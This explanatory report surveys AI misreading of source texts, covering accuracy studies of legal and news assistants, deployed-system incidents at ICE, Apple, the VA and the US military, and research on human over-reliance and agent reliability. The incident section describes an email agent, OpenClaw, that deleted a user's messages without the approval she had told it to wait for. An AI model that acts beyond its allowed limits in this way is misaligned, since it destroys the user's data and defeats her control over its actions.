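Westlaw's tool was accurate 42 percent of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point. This definition also covers a wrong statement of law with no source attached, even though the tool might not have misread anything.

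The accuracy figure therefore sets only a loose upper limit on how often Westlaw misdescribes a source. If none of its accurate answers did so, at most 58 percent of all its answers could have, and the true share may be much lower. The figure is also for 2024 products, which may have changed since.

### Answers about the news

News assistants usually have to find sources as well as read them. An answer can go wrong because the assistant chose a poor source, misreported a good one, or failed to link to a source. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covers all three problems.

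In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers and at least a minor issue in 81 percent.

| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
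| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact, or the reverse | 6% |

The sourcing figure is high mainly because of Gemini. Journalists found significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for each of the other two. Gemini gave no direct link to a source in 42 percent of its answers. It also often credited a broadcaster's reports while linking to another organization or to nothing. The prompts may have encouraged this, because each began by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible.

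Accuracy varied much less, with all four assistants having significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of their answers. Gemini's overall rate of significant issues, 76 percent of its answers, is therefore not evidence that it misread texts much more often than the others.

The sourcing and accuracy figures both include several kinds of error, so neither is a rate of misreading. These examples from the study show the different kinds.

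| What the assistant did | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered fentanyl-related goods. The page it cited described them as a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. | Misreading |
| ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister. | Misreading |
| Perplexity gave a quote from a Birmingham City Council spokesperson that the journalists could not find anywhere. | Fabrication |
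| Gemini presented claims about the Los Angeles fires as CBC reporting, but none of its five links led to CBC. | Sourcing |
| Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 to report that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway". | Outdated source |

The figures for quotes come closer to measuring misreading, because a journalist can compare a quote with its source word for word. Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotes, 12 percent had significant problems with them. The rate was 4 percent for Copilot and 20 percent for Gemini. These figures still don't isolate misreading, because they count invented quotes as well as altered ones.

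Small changes in wording can matter. A British man, Peter Sullivan, had his murder conviction overturned after 38 years in prison. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened the investigation after he was cleared, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was underway. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called ChatGPT's account unfair to the police and likely to bring a complaint.

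The study doesn't compare the AI answers with answers written by journalists, and the raters worked for organizations with an interest in how AI companies use their material. Many of the errors are easy to check, so these limitations don't make the findings wrong, but other raters might have judged differently which issues were minor and which were significant.

The BBC had run a smaller version in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. The share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant issues fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237. Most of the improvement was in areas other than accuracy. The share with significant accuracy issues fell only from 31 to 25 percent, and chance could account for a drop of that size in samples this small. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some products between the two rounds.

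### News tests in 2026

Later tests used different methods, so they don't show how much assistants have improved since the EBU study. Over two weeks in February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on same-day reports from six regional BBC services. The chatbots were GPT-5, the older GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4. The best answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

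Multiple-choice answers are easier to score than written ones, and they give a model fewer opportunities to add a false detail or alter a quote. The average also hides weaknesses reported in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, where accuracy was lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

Chatbots did better with false premises in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot given this question rejected the premise, and on average the chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

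This is compatible with the results of Suzgun and colleagues. A false story that has spread widely may have prompted published corrections that a chatbot can find. When a question gets one small detail wrong, there may be no correction to find, so the chatbot has to notice the mismatch by reading the report carefully.

The NPR test also compared chatbots with ordinary web search, which many people would otherwise use. Chatbots were less likely than search engines to leave a false story unchallenged, but the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. The test did not compare chatbots with journalists or professional fact-checkers.

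Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, found far more errors in another 2026 test than Suzgun and colleagues did. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30 percent of the answers, ranging from 9 percent for ChatGPT to 43 percent for Grok. Among answers to questions about elections, nearly 36 percent had at least one error.

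Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with help from subject experts. It reports that the model's grades match the experts' much better than an ordinary model's would. The grader could still make mistakes, which would affect the error rates. Anthropic responded by asking to review the data. The errors included wrong dates, numbers and attributions, any of which could come from misreading a source or using a bad one.

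### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These figures look comparable when they stand side by side, but each describes something different.

| Study | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office | Summaries withdrawn as inaccurate or incomplete | 9% |
| EBU | Answers with quotes that had significant problems in those quotes | 12% |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Medical abstracts that a newer model's summary broadened, with a simple request | 14% to 71% |
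| Bedi and colleagues | Altered exam questions answered wrongly | 16% to 57% |
| Forum AI | Answers with at least one factual error | About 30% |
| EBU | Answers with a significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Westlaw answers that were not accurate | 58% |

When one mistake is enough to fail an answer, a chatbot that writes long answers can have a higher error rate than one that writes short answers, even if its individual statements are just as reliable. Suppose each statement has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with ten statements then has an 18 percent chance of containing an error, and one with thirty has a 45 percent chance.

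The choice of questions matters as much. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. With more questions like the first, the same assistants would have had a much lower overall error rate. Bedi and colleagues altered their questions to make familiar answers unavailable, so their rates are an even weaker guide to ordinary use.

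Error categories can't be added together either, because one answer can have several problems. The four problems in the EBU table sum to 71 percent, well above the overall 45 percent. Studies also differ in how serious a problem must be to count as an error. Peters and Chin-Yee count a change of tense that many readers would overlook, while the EBU's 45 percent excludes minor issues.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the models are tested on the same texts with the same definition of an error. They can show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened fewer medical conclusions than ChatGPT-4o, or that reasoning models handled the altered exam questions better. But they still count all errors equally. A wrong date in an asylum summary might make an applicant's account seem inconsistent and affect the decision, while the same mistake in a news answer might do no harm.

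## Reported incidents in deployed systems

Incident reports describe the consequences of wrong answers, because people tend to discover the errors after something has gone wrong. Studies of error rates don't usually cover those consequences. Incident reports are less informative about the errors themselves, because officials and journalists call almost any AI mistake a "hallucination" and the text that the system worked from is often private or secret.

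An incident counts as a misreading here if it passes three tests:

- The system had the relevant text.
- Its output conflicts with that text, or ignores something the text plainly implies.
- A competent person would have read the same text correctly.

If the system never had the text, it may have guessed or fabricated its answer. If the output agrees with the text, the fault is in the source or the instructions. If careful people would have made the same mistake, the text was probably unclear.

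### Résumés with the word "officer"

In January 2026, NBC News reported that an AI tool had put recruits to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, into the wrong training program. The story came from two unnamed officials, and The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* details their account.

During a hiring surge in the fall of 2025, ICE used an AI tool to find applicants who qualified for a shorter training program for experienced law enforcement officers. That program is four weeks online, while other recruits take an eight-week course in person at a federal academy in Georgia. The tool selected everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including people who had been some other kind of officer and people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. According to officials,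 it classed most of the new applicants as experienced, though many had never worked for a police force or a federal law enforcement agency. ICE gave them the online course, and many went to field offices without attending the academy.

If the officials are right, the tool misread the résumés by mistaking applicants who hoped to become officers for people who already were. A person reading the résumés would have noticed the difference, and ICE turned to manual review to fix the problem. The error resembles the shortcuts that researchers found in early reading systems, since the tool relied on one word instead of the meaning of the whole document. But the press accounts don't identify the tool, and a simple keyword filter with no language model would make the same mistake. The case is therefore better evidence of how a misread word can affect an organization than of how well language models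 read.

The harm is hard to judge because the officials did not know how many recruits the error had affected or how many of those had begun making arrests. They said field offices give new officers more training before sending them onto the street, and that the affected recruits had probably received it. ICE found the error more than a month into the hiring surge, according to The Daily Beast, and began calling recruits back to the academy. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, did not immediately answer The Independent's request for comment.

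ICE was also deliberately shortening its basic course at the time. According to records described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it cut three-quarters of the hours for evaluating recruits' practical skills, and more than 900 officers had completed a shortened course by January 1. Some undertrained officers may therefore have been in field offices that winter because of the shortened course rather than the tool.

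### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's case is easier to classify, because both the original texts and the summaries were short and many people saw them. In late 2024 newer iPhones began using a small language model to condense groups of notifications into a line or two. In November the iPhone summary of a New York Times alert about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, was "Netanyahu arrested". In December the BBC complained to Apple about a summary under its name containing the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this.

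The Netanyahu summary passes all three tests. The model was given the alert, the summary reported an arrest where the alert reported a warrant, and few adults would confuse the two. Without defending the summaries as accurate, Apple first promised to label them more clearly as AI-generated, then suspended them for news apps in January 2025.

The error was small in one sense, since the summary kept the right person and subject. But the phone displayed the summary under a news organization's name, and anyone who did not open the alert had nothing to compare it with.

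### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

A single tool can make several kinds of error. In June 2025 ProPublica reported on software that had reviewed contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays disability benefits for veterans. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, wrote the first version on his second day on the job. It used older OpenAI models and labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them.

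The program first prompted a model to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, then prompted it to classify the contract as munchable or not. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica obtained the code and the instructions, which makes it possible to tell the errors apart.

| What the tool did | Did it have the right text? | Kind of error |
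|---|---|---|
| Took an unrelated number on the page for the contract's value | Yes | Misreading |
| Gave an inflated value from an outdated version of the contract | No, only the old version | Outdated source |
| Flagged a contract for which it had marked every field "not found" | Apparently not | Guess |
| Flagged office internet service because it was not direct patient care | Yes | Poor instructions |

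The contract for which no information was found was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The full document called the lifts "critical safety devices". The model recommended cancellation, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". If the description of the lifts came after the first 10,000 characters, the model could not have read it. If it came earlier, the model missed it and the error was a misreading. Either way, a competent reviewer with no information about a contract would have asked for the document instead of recommending cancellation.

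The tool's most conspicuous error was valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. This error is harder to classify, and ProPublica describes the figures both as hallucinations and as misreadings. Where a contract contained several amounts and the model picked the wrong one, it misread the text. But the same wrong amount is unlikely to have appeared in 1,100 separate contracts, so many of these values may not have come from the contracts at all.

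Lavingia acknowledged the code made mistakes and told ProPublica he would never recommend running it and acting on its output. He also said VA staff later corrected the contract values and nobody canceled a contract without human review. The VA defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

It is unclear how much the tool affected which contracts the VA canceled. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had canceled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The VA had canceled nearly 600 contracts in all, but it may have chosen many of them for other reasons. According to ProPublica, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King later complained that a list of contracts the VA gave them was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

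### Disability claims

The VA also uses automation to prepare veterans' disability claims. Its Automated Decision Support tool, introduced in December 2021, gathers a veteran's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. If it finds too little evidence, it orders a medical examination. If it finds enough, the claim goes to an employee, who refers to the summary when deciding how severe the condition is and whether military service caused it. The tool doesn't set the payment.

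The Beam, an investigative newsroom at Arizona State University, found that employees had complained about the tool to Congress and to veterans' groups. In 2025 the American Legion, one of those groups, visited VA offices in Chicago, Louisville and Puerto Rico. Employees there reported that the tool often missed details and failed to extract critical evidence from documents.

The best-documented case in which an automated tool may have misread veterans' records comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over benefits. In a 2025 case, the board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's actual treatment records. The VA had denied the veteran's asthma claim without providing an examination, and the judge sent the case back. It is unclear whether the tool had all of the treatment records in a form it could process.

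A 2024 case about hearing loss is less clear. A review found that an automated system had overlooked relevant evidence in the file, but the veteran also submitted further medical records, which the system had not had, before the VA raised the disability rating. The increase may therefore be partly due to the new records.

Some also blame the tool for a surge in errors across the system. By law, the VA must help veterans gather evidence for their claims, and it records an error when it fails. It recorded more than 66,000 of these errors in fiscal year 2021, just before it introduced the tool, and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. A lawyer who specializes in veterans' appeals told The Beam there could be "no doubt" that the tool had contributed. A Democratic aide on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee blamed it directly.

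The VA denies this. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told The Beam there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the increase to appeals, because the VA looks for these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision, and the number of denials that veterans sent to higher-level review had quadrupled since 2020.

A rough calculation suggests that he is right about much of the increase. If reviewers had examined four times as many decisions and found errors at the same rate, the 66,000 errors would have become 264,000. That increase would account for about three-quarters of the actual rise to 329,000, although the periods don't match exactly. But more appeals alone can't explain why reviewers sent back 35 percent of the decisions they examined in fiscal 2026, up from 23 percent in 2021. When The Beam gave Slaven these figures, he did not address them.

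Even the rising share doesn't show that the tool was responsible. The VA's statistics don't distinguish automated mistakes from human ones, and an employee can also fail to request a record or order an examination. Veterans and their lawyers may have become better at choosing which denials to challenge, and reviewers may have become stricter. The tool's use grew steadily over the same five years, so any other factor that grew steadily would match the rise equally well.

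The VA could test the claim with data it should already have. It introduced the tool for some medical conditions before others and extended it gradually to more offices. If the tool causes errors, errors should increase for a condition once the tool starts handling it, compared with conditions that employees still handle alone.

The VA's own evidence of improvement doesn't settle the matter either. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was rising. The VA had checked a sample of approved and denied claims and found that it had handled close to 94 percent of the conditions correctly, the best figure in two years. This is a better guide to overall accuracy than appeals, which cover only the decisions that veterans dispute. But overall accuracy can rise while one tool makes things worse, if other parts of the process improve enough.

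### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a much more dangerous error. In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Service members were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot's help. The chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and officials called off the operation.

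The account comes from four people whom CNN did not name. One called the report "entirely false" and another said it "almost started a war". Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives the steps CNN's sources described. The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

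If the sources are right, the chatbot's output was wrong, but that doesn't show that it misread anything. Nobody has published the manifest, the intercepts or the chatbot's answer, and CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. Several explanations would fit the published facts.

| What may have happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| The manifest clearly listed an ordinary product, and the chatbot reported weapons parts | Misreading |
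| The manifest did not identify the material, and the chatbot supplied an identity for it | Fabrication |
| An intercepted message described the cargo wrongly, and the chatbot repeated it | Bad source |
| The manifest listed something with both civilian and military uses, and the chatbot assumed the worst | Poor judgment about an unclear text |

Other news outlets retold the story in ways that favor different explanations. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave the chatbot details from the manifest along with the classified material, so the chatbot would have had at least some of the relevant text. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot "made up a conclusion", and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*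 says it invented the cargo details. Both descriptions suggest fabrication. These outlets relied on CNN's reporting, so their wording is not independent evidence of what the chatbot did.

It is just as hard to tell whether a competent reader would have avoided the mistake. Officials discovered it when they examined the intelligence, which suggests that a careful person could have, but they may have had information that the chatbot lacked. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the intelligence originated answered CNN's questions, so there is no official version to compare with the sources' account. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or which model it used.

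### An instruction lost on the way

AI agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so an agent that misses an instruction can act on its mistake. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, reported on X that an agent called OpenClaw, which she had connected to her email, began deleting messages without asking. She had told it to suggest messages to delete or archive and to wait for her approval before doing anything. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

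Yue had tried the same workflow on a small test inbox without trouble. She thought her much larger real inbox had reached the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. When this happens, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter summary, and she believed the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

If so, the model no longer had the instruction when it deleted the messages. The misreading would have happened earlier, when the software summarized the conversation and left out the one sentence that limited what the agent could do. Which step failed made no difference to Yue, who had given the instruction to a single product, and a competent human assistant would have remembered it.

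The diagnosis is Yue's own, and nobody has published an independent investigation. It is plausible, though, and it describes a different failure from those that Laban and colleagues measured in long conversations, where the earlier messages were still in the model's input.

### Rates, trends and unreported cases

None of these incidents can be used to calculate an error rate, because the number of correct outputs is unknown. In the Home Office's asylum trial, by contrast, specialists checked every summary, so they could calculate the share they withdrew. ICE's officials could not even say how many recruits the tool had misclassified. More than 1.3 million US military personnel used the military's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar. One false report about a ship, which may not have come from that platform, is almost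 no evidence of how accurate the other answers were.

An increase in incidents doesn't prove that systems are getting worse. The VA's claims tool handled nearly 300,000 decisions in 2023, or about 25,000 a month, and up to 50,000 a month by April 2026. At a constant error rate, it would now make up to twice as many mistakes a month. The number of news stories is an even poorer measure, because one account can produce many. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, has an entry on ICE that reproduces an article from The Independent. That article relied on NBC News, which relied on two officials.

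Many errors never become reported incidents. A veteran who accepts a wrong denial doesn't appear in the VA's error count, and one who is overpaid has no reason to appeal. The ship's story became public months later, only because people who knew about it spoke to reporters. According to The Indian Express, one of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but secrecy makes them hard for outsiders to count. The press also rarely reports errors that someone corrects before they cause trouble, or documents that a system reads correctly. Press reports therefore can't show whether serious misreadings are rare or just rarely discovered.

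## Why misreadings escape human checks and add up

A misreading does little damage if someone notices it before anyone acts on it. Brittle errors are worrying because people often won't notice them. Users can't tell which answers to doubt, and reviewers accept wrong answers that look plausible. The errors can also add up, because a single system can repeat one error across thousands of similar documents, and small error rates compound when a task has many steps. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false while the others hold.

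### Guessing where a model will fail

People usually judge someone's abilities by generalizing from a few examples. An accountant who can prepare a company's tax return can surely add two numbers, so nobody tests the addition. The same habit can mislead people about AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

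*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a simple example of how this can make a better model do worse. One model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger model can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose users discover the weaker model's limits and give it 100 problems, all arithmetic, but trust the stronger model with 100 problems of each of the three kinds. The weaker model makes no errors. The stronger model gets the single-variable problems wrong, a third of its total, although it is at least as good as the weaker model on every question.

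To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. In one case, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after some swaps in a soccer match. People who saw this became more confident that the model would correctly answer a nearly identical question about Alice, which it got wrong.

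Vafa and colleagues then trained BERT to predict people's revisions, and used its predictions to estimate how much people would trust eight models. Their score is higher when people trust right answers and distrust wrong ones. If *b* is the probability people assign to a model answering a question correctly, the score for that question is *b* when the model is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. They divide the average score by its highest possible value to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight *α* is larger when misplaced trust does more harm. It is 1 for someone who uses a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, and 99 for someone who wants to be 99 percent sure.

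Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored highest at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99 percent threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can create false confidence where errors have serious consequences. But the reversal is slight, since GPT-4 still led at 90 percent and the best score at 99 percent, from the small Alpaca 7B, was only 0.392. The score at 99 percent depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means people would have given it roughly a 60 percent chance of getting those questions right. This was true of all eight models, which is stronger evidence of misplaced trust than the small differences between them.

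Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a level of difficulty at which people could safely trust a model. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released from 2020 to 2023, and rated each question by how hard people expected it to be. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and changes to a supplied text. In one text question, the model must list the drugs a patient takes, using a paragraph that also names drugs he can't take.

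Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, so a user's sense of difficulty is some guide to where errors will occur. But the models also failed on very easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and it came close to a perfect score across the easier half of the difficulty scale only in science. Later models were also less likely to leave a question unanswered and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead, so users lost the warning that a missing answer provides.

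Neither study included models that reason at length before answering. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning models of that year still failed on problems that people find easy. It also describes a test made of famous puzzles, simplified until the answers were trivial. Models at the time solved the originals but tended to fail the simplified versions, in ways that suggested they had memorized the originals. A model could fail a simplified puzzle even when it could solve another problem with the same logic. A model that answers the famous puzzle instead of the one on the page has misread it, and a user who has watched it solve the harder original would hardly expect that mistake.

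*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that increasing the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, widened the gap between what people and the model find hard. The model also wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that people find hard, including ones well within its ability, so a user can't take a long chain of reasoning as a sign that the model is struggling.

Errors that surprise a casual user may still be predictable with better tools. In the same study, the model's internal activity predicted its success before it wrote anything. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the demands of each question on 18 scales and uses the ratings to predict success on new questions and benchmarks. Unaided human judgment can also help. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, people's ratings of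 difficulty tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own stated confidence did. These results are less help to an office worker who sees only a finished summary.

### Reviewers who accept wrong answers

Reviewers who don't know which outputs are risky have to check all of them, and most will be correct. With a 1 percent error rate, a reviewer reads 99 good summaries for each bad one. Reviewers could then miss many of the bad ones because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

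In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues tested how well people catch model errors. Participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or not an answer, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers. They missed few enough errors for review to be dependable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are quick to check. They did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though the models made more errors on harder questions.

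Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance, but lack of knowledge could explain much of it. Most participants were not experts, and someone who can't solve a graduate chemistry problem will struggle to check a solution. Participants judged only model outputs, so the study can't show whether they would have been more critical of a person's answers. Checking a summary is more like checking an anagram, because the reviewer can go back to the source. But rereading a 50-page transcript takes far longer, and a reviewer who reads all of it saves little time by having the summary.

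Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment with management consultants that comes closer to isolating the effect of AI output on people's work. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar. Consultants who recognized bad output could have ignored it and worked as usual, losing little more than time. The simplest explanation for the worse results is that some of them accepted answers worse than they would have produced themselves. The experiment used AI from 2023, and better models would presumably mislead people on fewer tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch more of the errors that remain.

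Review also requires staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to the agency's resources and contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let them run without a person in the loop only if they had minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework was in place, and networks and tools were continuously monitored.

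Rojas was speaking about AI tools and agents in general, not about document review, and his remarks don't establish the department's policy. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favored keeping humans involved. The safeguards Rojas described would do little about misreadings. Network monitoring can reveal that an agent has opened a system it shouldn't use, but it wouldn't flag an agent that opened the right letter and reported the opposite of what the letter said.

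### The same error in every similar case

When many employees read letters, they make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice them. A single system can make the same mistake on every letter with the same feature, as the tool that sorted ICE recruits reportedly did with the word "officer". An outsider who discovered such a weakness could also exploit it.

Not every misreading repeats this way. On the car wash question, GPT-5 changed its answer between tries, but most of the 53 models tested were wrong every time. When a model's errors are that consistent, they don't average out over more documents.

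Organizations could limit the damage by using several models, provided the models fail differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing results from two public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both had answered incorrectly.

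| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Switching between the best models from different companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* similarly reports that different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

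Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people would probably agree on those too. Errors in the answer key would also raise the figure, because accurate models would choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The tests mostly measure knowledge, so they don't show how often two models misread the same document.

Shared errors also weaken automated checking. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grader accepted any wrong answer it had also given, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. A second model that checks summaries could likewise approve a misreading it would have made itself.

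Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If every firm used the same model and got the same ranking, the figure would be 75 percent. Some of the applicants who got no interview in the simulation may have been unsuited to the job, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. The simulation therefore shows how strongly the models' decisions overlap but doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

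Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text made different questions easier or harder for different models. This is compatible with the finding of Kim and colleagues, who instead compared the wrong answers that two models gave to the same question. A second model should therefore be good at catching errors that depend on the surrounding text, but much worse at catching errors that come from a shared habit, such as preferring to walk short distances.

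### Many steps

An agent may have to read dozens of messages, records and search results to complete one task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ. With a 99 percent chance of success at each step, the chance of getting all 50 steps right is about 60 percent.

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent, and this changes the result considerably. The same unclear sentence may cause several errors, an agent may notice and fix a mistake, or its accuracy may fall as the task gets longer.

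| Assumption about the 50 steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1% error rate, with never more than one error in the same task | 50% |
| 1% error rate, independent | 61% |
| 1% error rate, independent, and the agent fixes half of its errors | 78% |
| 1% error rate, with all errors in the same few tasks | 99% |
| 1% error rate for 25 steps and 3% for the next 25, independent | 36% |

If an agent's error rate averages 1 percent per step, its chance of completing a 50-step task without an error must lie between 50 and 99 percent. Assuming that errors are independent gives the familiar figure of 60 percent, which is close to the worst case. That figure is too low for an agent whose errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, but too high if the 1 percent rate comes from short tests and the agent becomes less accurate later in a long task.

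The formula also treats all failures as equally serious. Suppose an agent misreads a customer's travel date in step 2, then searches for, books and confirms a flight on that date. If one error is enough to spoil the task, the later steps don't make failure more likely, but they make it more serious because the agent has now bought a ticket for the wrong day.

Success over longer tasks seems to follow a similar pattern. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people up to 16 hours. If the chance of failure per hour were constant, the model would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about five hours, and 99 percent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The paper compares the task lengths at which leading models succeed 80 and 50 percent of the time, and finds that their success still falls faster than people's as tasks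 get longer. Those failures have many causes besides misreading.

An agent that knew when it had gone wrong could stop and ask for help. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success, though most could predict somewhat better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

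### Measuring the reliability of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rising accuracy solves these problems by itself. It covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They repeated each task five times and also received five paraphrases of each instruction.

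The study's twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to changes, the agent's ability to predict its own success, and the severity of its errors. An agent's consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which it completes a given task. Suppose two agents both succeed 60 percent of the time. The first always completes the same six tasks out of ten and fails the other four, so *p* is always 1 or 0 and its score is 1. The second completes every task in three runs out of five, so its score is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. An organization can avoid giving the first agent the four tasks it fails, but the second may fail any of the ten.

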